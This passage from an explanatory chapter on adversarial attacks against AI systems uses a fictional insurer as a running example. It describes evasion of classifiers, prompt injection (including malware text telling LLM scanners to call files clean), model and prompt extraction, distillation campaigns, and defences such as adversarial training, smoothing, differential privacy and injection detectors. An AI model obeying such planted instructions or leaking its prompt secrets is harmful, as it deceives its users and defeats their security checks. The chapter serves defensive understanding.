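The input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and ‖*d*‖ measures the size of the change. Researchers call the altered input *x* + *d* an adversarial example. The limit ε is needed because a large enough change would alter the correct answer. If someone replaces a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, for example, the new label is correct. In image research, ε is often so small that a person sees no difference.

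Vassilev and colleagues trace adversarial examples against spam filters to 2004. In 2013, two teams independently found an effective way to produce them for neural networks.

Size is a poor measure of what a fraudster can do. Under the formula given earlier, the false £6,000 claim from someone with two earlier claims has *z* = 0.2. Its distance from the decision boundary is

$$\frac{0.2}{\sqrt{0.2^2+1^2}}\approx0.196$$

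The smallest change that would cross the classifier's decision boundary reduces the amount claimed by £38 and the number of earlier claims by 0.19. A claimant can't have 0.19 fewer earlier claims, so they have to claim at least £1,000 less.

Other attackers face similar limits. Altered malware must still run and do its damage, a phishing page must still look like the bank's, and spam must still persuade its reader. Vassilev and colleagues cite two studies of network security in which methods borrowed from image research produced changes that no real attacker could make. But malware doesn't have to look the same to a person, so its author can change much of the file as long as the program still works.

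An adversarial example that fools one model often fools another, which researchers call transfer. An attacker who can't examine Wexcombe's classifier might therefore learn something useful from a similar model, so keeping a model secret helps less than a company might expect. One explanation for transfer is that models trained for the same task learn overlapping decision boundaries. Transfer also depends on how vulnerable the target is and how complex the substitute model is.

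### Evasion and prompt injection

Evasion makes a classifier mislabel an input, while prompt injection makes an AI system take an action that nobody authorised. In EchoLeak, the attacker's email evaded Microsoft's injection classifier, and Copilot then followed the instructions in it. A better classifier might have stopped that email, but it would not have made Copilot less likely to follow any instructions that got through. Attackers can often evade the filters that guard LLMs by adapting to them.

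Evasion and prompt injection are harder to distinguish when an LLM acts as a judge, for example by deciding whether a file is malicious. The judge's only action may be to output a label, so an instruction that changes the label is both evasion and injection.

Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a malware sample containing an instruction for any AI model examining it to report it as clean. The instruction failed against both OpenAI models the researchers tried. They called it both an evasion mechanism and an attempted prompt injection. ESET's *GuardBreaker* describes a script that a Russia-aligned group used against a target in Ukraine in 2026. The script contained text meant to make an LLM scanner stop inspecting the file, which ESET classes as prompt injection. Both samples would also fit MITRE's "Defense Evasion" category, which MITRE defines by the attacker's aim of avoiding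 detection.

Both terms are worth recording because "evasion" describes the attacker's intended result and "injection" describes the means, which affects the choice of defence. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) recommends building scanners that treat text inside a file as evidence and never as instruction. This is sound advice, but current models can't follow it reliably, and it doesn't solve the problem of false evidence. The earliest malware in Fetterman's collection included a false description of what its code did, which a judge could believe without obeying any instruction.

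Fetterman's team at the security company Cisco Talos collected 84 malware samples of this kind, from four families, between January 2025 and July 2026. The most effective techniques changed the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. The text is easy to add, and at least four groups or individuals copied one version word for word. But the text only works if the LLM can read it, so defenders can search for it as a sign of malware.

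An LLM judge that can use tools is a greater risk. Check Point Research notes that some malware analysts let an LLM run commands on their machines. A successful injection there could make the LLM run an attacker's commands as well as produce a wrong verdict.

### Cases outside the laboratory

ID.me, a face recognition service, checked the identity of people who claimed unemployment benefits from US states. In the second half of 2020, it found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, according to Vassilev and colleagues. People wore masks, used deepfakes or presented pictures of somebody else. US prosecutors later said that a man had used wigs to get fake driving licences past the service as part of a $2.5 million fraud. These cases don't fit the formula for evasion well, because a picture of another person is not a small change to one's own face. The 80,000 figure includes only attempts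 that ID.me noticed, so it is a poor guide to how many succeeded.

Real attackers also seem to use simpler methods than researchers do. One team examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and showed no sign of having calculated the best change. The detector had at least passed these pages to human analysts, and the sample would not have included any pages that it confidently mislabelled.

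Researchers have produced most of the other well-known cases. One team trained its own model and used what the team learned from it to evade the filter of Proofpoint, an email security company. In July 2019, the security firm Skylight Cyber showed that simple additions to known malware could get it past Cylance's AI-based antivirus product. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) says the method worked on about 85% of the malicious files tested, while Cylance's own tests found 50%. Either rate is serious because an attacker did not need to rewrite the malware.

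Cylance released a patch three days after learning of the flaw. The company added checks for tampering, trained the model to detect when a few features had too much influence, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center expected this to stop the published attack but thought the remaining features would almost certainly allow others. It advised developers to keep using conventional signatures and rules alongside machine learning.

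Not every product fails as Cylance's did. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) tested altered malware on VirusTotal, which at the time combined results from 70 antivirus engines. Most of the ten leading products resisted the altered malware well, but some other engines were highly vulnerable.

### Two studies of how evasion succeeds

Commercial detectors usually have several layers, whose design the companies keep secret. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, therefore built a detector of their own with three layers:

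1. Signatures, which are patterns taken from known malware, catch familiar files.
2. A classifier examines the file without running it.
3. Another classifier examines what the program does in an emulator, which imitates a Windows computer.

The researchers tested 37 versions of this system, each set to wrongly flag about 1% of legitimate programs. They altered 700 malware samples to simulate four attackers. One knew nothing about the system, one knew only the signatures, one knew only the second layer's model, and one knew both. The researchers counted an attack on a sample as successful if any of that attacker's methods got it past the system.

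In the standard version, the signatures stopped about 75% of attacks when the attackers did not know the signatures, but about 25% when they did. This supports the advice to keep signatures, but their protection depends partly on secrecy. Some antivirus products store their signatures on customers' computers, where an attacker may be able to extract them.

The standard version was the most robust overall, but it took at least four seconds per file on average because it ran most legitimate programs in the emulator. One much faster version caught about 96% of ordinary malware, but its third layer stopped almost none of the altered files that got past the first two. A buyer who compared only normal detection rates would have missed this weakness. Real attackers might do better, because the researchers designed their attacks against the early layers and did not tune them against the whole system.

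*Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues, 2026) examines how much effort it takes to evade phishing classifiers. The researchers trained four kinds of classifier on a set of 11,055 websites, each described by 30 features. The classifiers were 93% to 97% accurate on ordinary test data. For each phishing site that a classifier detected, the researchers then calculated the set of changes that would get it past the classifier with the least effort. A change that takes up to a day counted as one or two units of effort, and one that takes weeks, such as building up traffic to a site, counted as at least four.

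The median cost of evasion was 2 for all four classifiers, and roughly 80% or more of the changes involved the same few low-cost features. Using fewer features helped only if the researchers removed all the low-cost ones that mattered. A set of eight mostly high-cost features still had a median evasion cost of 2 because it included one low-cost feature. Allagan and colleagues conclude that the cost of changing features limits robustness more than the type of model does. Their proof supports this less than it seems to, because it assumes that some sites can evade every classifier with one low-cost change. The experiment is better evidence, although the researchers altered lists of features rather than live websites.

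Wexcombe's formula shows why using features that are hard for an attacker to change makes evasion harder. A claimant can easily change the amount but can't erase an earlier claim from the company's records. With no earlier claims, claims of up to £15,000 aren't investigated. Each earlier claim lowers that limit by £5,000, so a fraudster with two can get no more than £5,000 without investigation.

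### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, developers generate adversarial examples while the model is learning and add them to the training data with their correct labels. The aim is to find parameters θ that keep the error small even after the most damaging change within the limit:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|d\|\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x+d),\,y\big)\right]$$

*L* is the loss, a number that is larger when the model's answer is worse. The inner part finds the worst change for each example, and the outer part adjusts the model to reduce the loss under that change. Training takes a lot of computation because the search has to run again as the model changes.

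Training against stronger attacks generally produces more robust models. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained a program to evade Android malware detectors with access only to their verdicts. It succeeded 78.8% of the time on average across seven detectors. Adversarial training with the same program produced detectors that withstood a wider range of attacks than those trained with earlier methods.

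However, adversarial training does not guarantee protection, because an attacker may find a change that the training missed. It also usually makes a model less accurate on ordinary inputs. Suppose Wexcombe wants to catch fraudsters who reduce a claim by up to £2,000 to avoid investigation. A £2,000 reduction lowers *z* by 0.4, so the company would have to investigate every claim with *z* above −0.4, which corresponds to a fraud probability above about 0.40 instead of 0.50. It would then also investigate all the honest customers whose scores fall between those two figures. A better model might separate the groups using other information, but if an honest claim and an altered false one look identical, no classifier can label both correctly.

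### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can guarantee that no change below a certain size will alter a label. It works with any classifier:

1. Software makes many copies of the input and adds different random noise to each.
2. The classifier labels every copy.
3. The system returns the most common label.

A small change by an attacker has little effect on the vote because the random noise is much larger. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the result stays the same for any change shorter than

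$$R=\frac{s}{2}\big(F(p_A)-F(p_B)\big)$$

Here *s* is the noise level and *F* is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The top label has a probability of at least *p<sub>A</sub>* on a noisy copy, and every other label has a probability of at most *p<sub>B</sub>*. If *s* = 0.5, *p<sub>A</sub>* = 0.9 and *p<sub>B</sub>* = 0.1, then

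$$R=0.25\times\big(1.28-(-1.28)\big)\approx0.64$$

If each colour value in an image runs from 0 to 1, a change of this length could alter one value by 0.64 or 100 values by 0.064 each. The guarantee covers every change below that length, including those from attacks not yet invented. But it means only that the label will stay the same, so it can also apply to a wrong label. The guarantee also has a small chance of being wrong, because the software estimates the probabilities from a sample of noisy copies. More copies reduce that chance but take longer to process.

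More noise allows a larger guarantee but makes the input harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues measured this on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs:

| Size of change covered | Noise level | Correct on ordinary images | Correct with a guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

The method works poorly for text and software. A photograph is still recognisable with a little noise added, but random changes to a program's bytes will probably break it, and a word can't be adjusted slightly the way a pixel's brightness can. The length of a change is also the wrong measure of its effect. Adding "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning, while a malware author can add a large block of unused data without affecting what the program does. A guarantee against short changes would not cover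 that addition.

*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) notes that randomised smoothing significantly lowered the accuracy of a Windows malware detector. It proposes using monotonic detectors, in which adding certain features can never make a file look safer. This suits software better because it limits the direction of a change rather than its size. It should work well against attackers who pad malware with harmless material, but would not by itself stop those who remove the suspicious parts, as in the phishing study.

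Engineers can also use formal verification to prove that a network's label for an input stays the same when the input changes within a certain range. The method is hard to apply to large networks because it requires so much computation.

### Whether detection is easier

A filter that recognised an altered input could refuse to label it, and Wexcombe could then send the claim to an investigator. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proved that detecting altered inputs and classifying them correctly are closely linked tasks. Anyone with a detector that withstands changes up to size ε could use it to build a classifier that withstands changes up to ε/2.

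The proof builds a classifier from the detector. Suppose an attacker has moved an input by no more than ε/2. If the detector accepts the altered input, the classifier uses the detector's label. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches within ε/2 of the altered input for one the detector accepts, and uses its label. The original is one such input, so at least one exists. Any input the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so a detector that withstands changes of that size must have labelled it correctly.

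This search could take too much computing time to be practical, so nobody would build a filter this way. Tramèr uses the result to check whether claims about detectors are plausible. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, a detector that withstood changes of 8/255 with 90% accuracy would imply a classifier that withstood changes of 4/255 equally well. The best known classifier reached about 79%. Of 14 published detectors that Tramèr examined, 12 implied classifiers far better than any that existed, although none of the papers claimed such a breakthrough. Other researchers had already broken many of these detectors.

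The proof ignores computing time, so a practical detector might still be easier to build than a practical classifier. Tramèr doubts that this offers much hope, because a lack of training data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. For some tasks, mathematicians have proved that a classifier with high ordinary accuracy must be vulnerable to small changes. Because of the link between detectors and classifiers, a detector for those tasks can't avoid this trade-off by refusing to decide.

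The theorem applies to a detector that examines one input at a time, but a company can also look for patterns across many inputs. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A malware author with a copy of an antivirus product can run that many tests in private. But a claimant would have to submit each version of the claim to Wexcombe, and even a dozen similar claims from one customer should attract an investigator's attention.

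## Extraction of models, training data and prompts

A claimant who submits several versions of a claim to see which ones Wexcombe pays is also learning how the fraud classifier works. In an extraction attack, someone uses a system's answers to recover information that its owner wants to keep private:

| What the attacker recovers | Example at Wexcombe | Who loses most |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters or structure | The weights in the fraud formula | The model's owner |
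| Behaviour | A rival trains its own assistant on the answers of Wexcombe's | The model's owner |
| Training data | A phone number from the support tickets used for fine-tuning | The people in the data |
| System prompt | The policy search's instructions, and any password in them | The application's developer |
| Documents in the context | An internal memo that the search retrieved | Whoever the document concerns |

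In EchoLeak, an outsider stole documents through somebody else's copilot. In the attacks below, the attacker is the person asking the questions.

### How answers reveal a model

The score *z* in Wexcombe's fraud classifier comes from a linear model, which for *n* inputs has the form

$$z=b+w_1x_1+\dots+w_nx_n$$

The model has *n* + 1 unknown numbers: the *n* weights and the constant *b*. Each exact output gives the attacker one equation, so *n* + 1 inputs determine the whole model, provided that no equation follows from the others. If every test claim came from someone with one earlier claim, for example, the attacker could not separate the weight on earlier claims from the constant.

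Wexcombe's fraud formula has two inputs, so three answers are enough if the classifier returns *z*:

| Amount (£1,000s) | Earlier claims | *z* | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | The constant is −3 |
| 1 | 0 | −2.8 | The weight on the amount is 0.2 |
| 0 | 1 | −2 | The weight on earlier claims is 1 |

An exact probability would be just as useful, because *z* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). But a real claimant sees only whether Wexcombe pays at once or investigates, which shows which side of the decision boundary the claim falls on. Finding the boundary this way takes many more claims. A fraudster needs only the boundary, although even its exact location would not be enough to work out the weights, because doubling all three numbers leaves the boundary unchanged.

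Vassilev and colleagues credit Tramèr and colleagues with the first model-stealing attacks, which worked on logistic regressions, decision trees and neural networks that companies offered online. They also cite a proof that extracting an exact copy of a model is impossible in general. For example, swapping two internal units of a neural network, along with their connections, changes none of its outputs, so no query can reveal the original order. An attacker can instead try to build a different model that does the task about as well, but in the worst case this also takes an impractical amount of computation.

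### One layer of a commercial LLM

In 2024, Carlini and colleagues extracted part of several commercial LLMs using only ordinary query access. They recovered the undisclosed hidden dimension, which is the length of the vector that represents each token inside the model. They also recovered the embedding projection layer, the final step that turns such a vector into a score for every possible next token. Vassilev and colleagues note that this recovery was only "up to symmetries", meaning that Carlini and colleagues could not tell which of many equivalent sets of weights the model used.

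The attack did not recover the earlier layers, which do most of the model's computation, so nobody could have run a copy from the results. OpenAI and Google later changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.

### The disputes over distillation

A company can copy a model's abilities without its weights through distillation, which involves collecting a strong "teacher" model's answers and training a "student" model on them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that AI developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Disputes have arisen over Chinese companies that allegedly distilled American models without permission.

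OpenAI has complained about this since early 2025, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). It also made a disclosure about DeepSeek to the House Select Committee on China, and Just Security reports that it accused the company's employees of writing code to access US models. Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all published evidence of such campaigns in February 2026. Anthropic has given the most detailed figures:

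| Announced in 2026 | Accused company | Alleged exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 |
| February | Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million |
| February | MiniMax | Over 13 million |
| June | Alibaba | Nearly 29 million, April to June |
| September | Alibaba | Over 151 million, May to July |

The June figure comes from a letter to US senators described in Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026). The September figure comes from Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The two periods overlap, so the figures should not be added together.

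Anthropic says it traced the first three campaigns through network addresses and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If the attribution is right, this is good evidence of deliberate collection, but outsiders have to rely largely on Anthropic's account of its own logs.

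On September 30, OpenAI announced that it had disrupted a campaign to extract "protected reasoning", the internal working that its models do before they answer. According to the announcement, *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, the operators manipulated the models' interactions and did not break OpenAI's encryption or get into a database. OpenAI linked parts of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, says OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link.

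The accused companies have said little. Alibaba did not respond to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in June and did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the September figures. Moonshot did not respond to CyberScoop in July, when the US government accused it of using Anthropic's technology to build its main model, Kimi K3. China rejected that accusation and said its AI industry had progressed independently (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026). Researchers pointed to a lack of evidence, and some credited Kimi K3 with technical innovations of its own (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, 2026).

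The US government has taken the developers' side. In April, a White House memo quoted by ASIS accused China of industrial-scale distillation through tens of thousands of proxy accounts. Fudan University (2026) reports that both houses of Congress were advancing bills on distillation by May, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) named six companies and called distillation the core of their AI development. Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

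The agencies' advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but the original R1 could not have learned from GPT-5, because DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025 and OpenAI released GPT-5 that August. Later versions of DeepSeek's models could have. Counts of exchanges are also weak evidence for the claim about the "core", because they measure how much a company asked, not how much its model gained from the answers.

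### Attack or breach of contract

Fudan University describes distillation as a widely accepted industry technique. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, calls the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". A defender of the accused companies could add that they asked questions and received the answers the developer sells, which at most breaks a contract. Some of the developers' own language fits this view. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic accused the three Chinese labs of violating corporate law, but the passage it quoted mentions only terms of service and regional restrictions.

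Anthropic and the US agencies regard unauthorised distillation on this scale as an attack. Anthropic defines "illicit distillation" as an industrial-scale, covert campaign to replicate a model's capabilities without authorisation, and says it typically depends on fraud. The companies' suppliers allegedly open accounts with false identities, stolen credit cards and stolen API keys, the credentials that programs use to access a model.

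It makes more sense to judge each act separately than to choose one label for all of them. Using a stolen card or key is a crime whatever the thief asks the model. Tricking a model into revealing reasoning that its developer hides bypasses a technical restriction, so "attack" is a fair word for that too. But if a company opened an account in its own name, paid for it and trained a competing model on the answers, the complaint would mainly be about the contract. NIST's definition of model extraction does not settle whether distillation is an attack, because it covers learning a model's architecture and parameters, and a distilled model can imitate the original without revealing either.

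These campaigns can expose ordinary customers' conversations. Anthropic says that resellers of model access often save their users' conversations without consent, and that Chinese labs buy these conversations as training data. Moonshot and DeepSeek also allegedly passed live customer conversations, some containing sensitive information, through Claude. If Wexcombe bought cheap access from such a reseller, its customers' claims could be used to train another company's model.

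### Training data and membership inference

An LLM memorises some of its training text and can sometimes reproduce it. Carlini and colleagues first demonstrated this by planting canaries (artificial, easily recognised strings) in the training data and then extracting them from the model. Later studies extracted real training text from GPT-2. Vassilev and colleagues report that extraction works better when the attacker already knows part of the text. For example, researchers got LLMs to reproduce further fragments of New York Times articles from a single sentence. Larger models seem more likely to reproduce text exactly.

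Suppose Wexcombe fine-tunes a model on support tickets. Someone who knows how a neighbour's ticket begins might get the model to continue it with the neighbour's phone number. But the number could also be made up or belong to someone else, so the attacker would need a way to check it.

In **membership inference**, an attacker tests whether a record they already have was in the training data. The attack gives only a yes or no, whereas extraction recovers text, but the answer can still be sensitive. If Wexcombe trained a model only on claims it suspected of fraud, a "yes" would reveal that it had suspected the claimant. Attackers can also use membership inference to tell real training text from text the model made up.

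The method works because a model usually has a lower loss on examples it was trained on. The simplest version guesses "yes" whenever the loss is below a threshold. But a model also has a low loss on easy examples it has never seen, which causes false positives. Suppose 1,000 of Wexcombe's 100,000 customers are in the training data, and an attack detects 60% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. It would flag 600 people correctly and 4,950 wrongly, so a "yes" would be right only about 11% of the time.

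### Secrets in prompts

System prompts can be valuable because they may contain a company's expertise, and some developers put passwords in them. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study in which a few fixed queries extracted more than 60% of the prompts for some combinations of model and dataset.

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, tested how well common defences protect a prompt from a persistent attacker. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing. They put three secrets in a system prompt: an authentication token, a database ID and an escalation code. An automated attacker tried ten prompts per round and adapted to the responses. Both the attacker and the defender used Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters turned off.

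The researchers tested nine configurations in more than 20,000 attacks. They scored each response from 0 to 1, with 0.3 for each secret, and called a score of at least 0.9 critical:

| Defence | Round of the first critical leak |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| Input filter, with fixed patterns and an LLM classifier | 39 |
| Rules in the prompt against revealing secrets | 49 |
| Tags marking the user's text as data | 84 |
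| Instructions ranking the system prompt above the user | 247 |
| Security rules at both the start and the end of the prompt | 277 |
| Output filter | None in 500 rounds |
| All of the defences together | None in 500 rounds |
| All except the output filter | None in 5,000 attacks |

The output filter is ordinary application code that blocks any response containing text from the system prompt. Deep and colleagues report that the two configurations with this filter leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks, although the six runs of 5,000 they describe would total 30,000. They also conclude that every defence that relied on the model eventually broke, which is true of the defences they tested individually. The combination without the output filter leaked in 23 of 5,000 attacks, but its worst score was 0.1, too low to indicate a leak of even one complete secret.

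The output filter's perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems, because the filter and the scoring both checked only for exact copies. The researchers acknowledge that a model could have encoded or reworded a secret, getting it past the filter without it being counted as a leak. They also found that an attacker could learn something about a secret from changes in the model's refusals, which blocking copied text would not prevent. The test does support the claim that code can reliably block a known string, whatever the prompt.

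Short tests were misleading. Over 25 rounds, the defence with rules at both ends of the prompt leaked in 0.4% of cases, and its worst score was 0.05. By round 277, its worst score had reached 0.95. The researchers tested the defences on only one model, but they also tested three models with their normal safety settings and no added defence. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 leaked all three secrets within 10 rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reach its worst leak. Each model attacked itself, so Claude's result could be partly due to a weaker attacker.

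Prompts therefore should not contain secrets. If Wexcombe's policy search needs a password to look up claims, the company can keep the password on the server that runs the lookup tool. The model would request a lookup without receiving the password, so no question could make it reveal the password. Customers might still extract the prompt, so Wexcombe should write it on the assumption that they will.

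An output filter is much less useful for protecting documents in the context, because the policy search is supposed to quote them. Before it builds the context, the software has to exclude documents that the customer isn't allowed to read.

### Making a model harder to copy

**Query limits** make extraction slower and more expensive, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that motivated and well-resourced attackers can get round them. The alleged Alibaba campaign shows how attackers could do this by spreading queries across many accounts. According to CyberScoop, 25,000 accounts generated 28.8 million interactions over six weeks, an average of about 27 a day per account, no more than a busy programmer might send.

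**Less detailed outputs** reveal less per query. Wexcombe can tell claimants its decision without disclosing their fraud scores, and an LLM provider can withhold the probabilities of possible next tokens. However, some honest customers use those probabilities, and withholding them does not stop distillation, which can work from the text of the answers alone.

**Detection of unusual use** relies on patterns across accounts. A single request for data analysis is unremarkable, but Anthropic describes variations of the same prompt arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Resellers try to hide this by mixing in unrelated requests, and one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The NSA, CISA and FBI suggest watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance. They also recommend subtly altering responses to suspected distillers,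 which could harm honest customers. If a provider mistook Wexcombe's code agent for a distiller, the company might receive worse code without knowing why.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much a trained model can reveal about any one record in its training data. A training method *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record, and any set *S* of possible results,

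$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

The probabilities come from random noise that the method adds during training. A small ε means the results would be almost as likely without the record. Vassilev and colleagues describe δ as the probability that extra information leaks by accident, so δ should be tiny.

This definition directly limits membership inference. Suppose an attacker starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a customer's ticket was in the training data. If δ is zero, then whatever the attacker learns from the model, that estimate can rise to at most

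$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}$$

Differential privacy limits how accurately an attacker can guess whether a record was in the training data. If the record was equally likely to be in or out, the limit is *e*<sup>ε</sup>/(1 + *e*<sup>ε</sup>), which is 52% when ε is 0.1, 73% when it is 1 and over 99% when it is 5. The 2020 US Census used ε = 19.61, at which *e*<sup>ε</sup> is about 330 million and the formula guarantees almost nothing. The real protection may be much better, because the formula covers the worst case. Vassilev and colleagues therefore recommend also auditing a model, for example by adding canaries to the training data and measuring how much of them the model reveals.

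The usual way to train a model with differential privacy is to limit how much each example can change the weights and then add noise. More noise gives a smaller ε but usually a less accurate model, so developers often accept a large ε.

The protection also depends on what counts as one record. If Wexcombe protects each ticket with ε = 0.5, a customer with ten tickets is protected only with ε = 5, and the limit on the attacker's estimate rises from 62% to over 99%. To protect all customers equally, the company would have to count all of a customer's tickets as one record.

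Differential privacy protects against membership inference and the reconstruction of individual records, but it has no effect on these other risks:

- It does not prevent model extraction, because the guarantee covers the training data and not the weights.
- It does not hide general facts about the data, such as the share of tickets that mention flooding.
- It does not protect system prompts or retrieved documents, which reach the model after training.

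Removing a customer's data after training is harder than protecting it beforehand. Retraining the model without the data gives the strongest assurance but can be expensive, while cheaper "unlearning" methods that adjust the existing weights give weaker guarantees. Wexcombe could avoid much of the problem by deleting names, phone numbers and policy numbers from its tickets before fine-tuning, since the model only has to learn the company's style of reply.

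## Training models and filtering inputs to resist injected instructions

An output filter can stop Wexcombe's policy search from revealing a password, but it doesn't stop the copilot from obeying instructions in a repair firm's email. Developers try to prevent that by marking text from outsiders, training the model to ignore instructions in it, and scanning it with a separate detector. The most resistant models now withstand most known attacks, but an attacker who can make hundreds of attempts and adjust each one still succeeds fairly often.

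### Marking untrusted text

Hines and colleagues proposed spotlighting in 2024. The application alters outside text so that it looks different from the rest of the context, for example by putting a special character between the words of an email or by encoding the whole message. The system prompt tells the model to treat text in this form as material to work on and not to follow any instructions in it. Because the alteration runs through the whole text, the model doesn't have to keep track of where the text begins and ends.

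Prompt sandwiching is simpler. The application repeats the handler's request after the email, so the email is no longer the last thing in the context.

Wexcombe could add either method to its own software without access to the model's weights. But He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* that both rely on the model following the developer's instructions. An email that gets the model to disregard those instructions can also get it to disregard the instruction about the marks.

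### Training the model

The instruction hierarchy, which Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2024, ranks sources of text by authority. Developers train the model on examples in which sources conflict and the correct response follows the higher-ranked one. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a repair quote that contains an instruction to recommend the firm. The correct response summarises the quote and makes no recommendation.

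StruQ, short for "structured queries", comes closer to the interface Willison hoped for in 2022. The application puts the request and the data in separate fields marked with reserved tokens. It removes these tokens from any outside text so that outsiders can't forge them, but the model still has to learn what they mean. Developers therefore fine-tune it on examples with instructions planted in the data field and correct answers that respond only to the request.

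SecAlign trains the model on pairs of answers to the same input. One answer, *y*<sup>+</sup>, does what the user asked, and the other, *y*<sup>−</sup>, follows the planted instruction. The training reduces the loss

$$L=-\ln\sigma\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_0(y^+|x)}-\ln\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_0(y^-|x)}\right]\right)$$

Here π is the probability that the model gives to an answer, π<sub>0</sub> is the probability it gave before this training, and σ is the logistic function used in the fraud classifier. The constant β controls how strongly the training responds to a change in those probabilities. The loss falls when the good answer becomes more likely or the bad one less likely, so the model also learns which answers to avoid.

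Google DeepMind trains its Gemini models further to help them recognise attacks. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that defences looked stronger against fixed attacks, which reuse the same text, than against adaptive ones.

He and colleagues suggest that such gaps arise because developers often write their training attacks from a few templates, so the model learns to reject text that resembles them. An attacker can then express the same instruction in another style. The researchers' method, RETA, trains the model to check whether its next action follows from the user's request, which the attacker can't rewrite. It also rewards variety in the training attacks. In tests on two models, each of six adaptive attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time. The result is promising, but RETA's designers ran the tests, and many earlier defences also did well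 until other people attacked them.

### Detectors and false alarms

A detector examines each document before the LLM reads it. Most detectors are small language models fine-tuned on ordinary prompts and known attacks to label text as clean or injected. A company can put one in front of a model it rents.

Some detectors instead test what a document does to a model. DataSentinel gives a model the document and asks it to repeat a secret key and ignore the document's text. If the model fails to repeat the key, something in the document has probably redirected it. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the document probably caused it.

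Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a supplier screens one million documents a day for Wexcombe and its other customers, and ten are hostile. The detector catches 99% of hostile documents and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

| | Hostile | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |
| Alarms | 9.9 | 9,999.9 | 10,009.8 |

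The chance that an alarm is real is

$$\frac{0.99\times10}{0.99\times10+0.01\times999{,}990}\approx0.001$$

or about one in 1,000. If each alarm took two minutes to check, the supplier would need about 42 people working eight-hour days to find ten hostile documents. It could block every flagged document automatically, but customers would then lose access to 10,000 honest ones a day.

Raising the catch rate to 100% would stop only one more attack every ten days. Lowering the false-positive rate would help reviewers far more, but it would have to fall from 1% to about 0.001% for half the alarms to be real. Attacks may also be rarer than in this example. The GitHub search described earlier found about one hidden attack in 3.3 million items, and at that rate the same detector would raise about 33,000 false alarms for each real attack.

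Blocking harmless text also stops agents from finishing their work. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed when not under attack. Two detectors, PIGuard and one from Protect AI, reduced that share by a quarter to a half on every model tested, because they removed material the agents needed.

### Fixed tests and adaptive attacks

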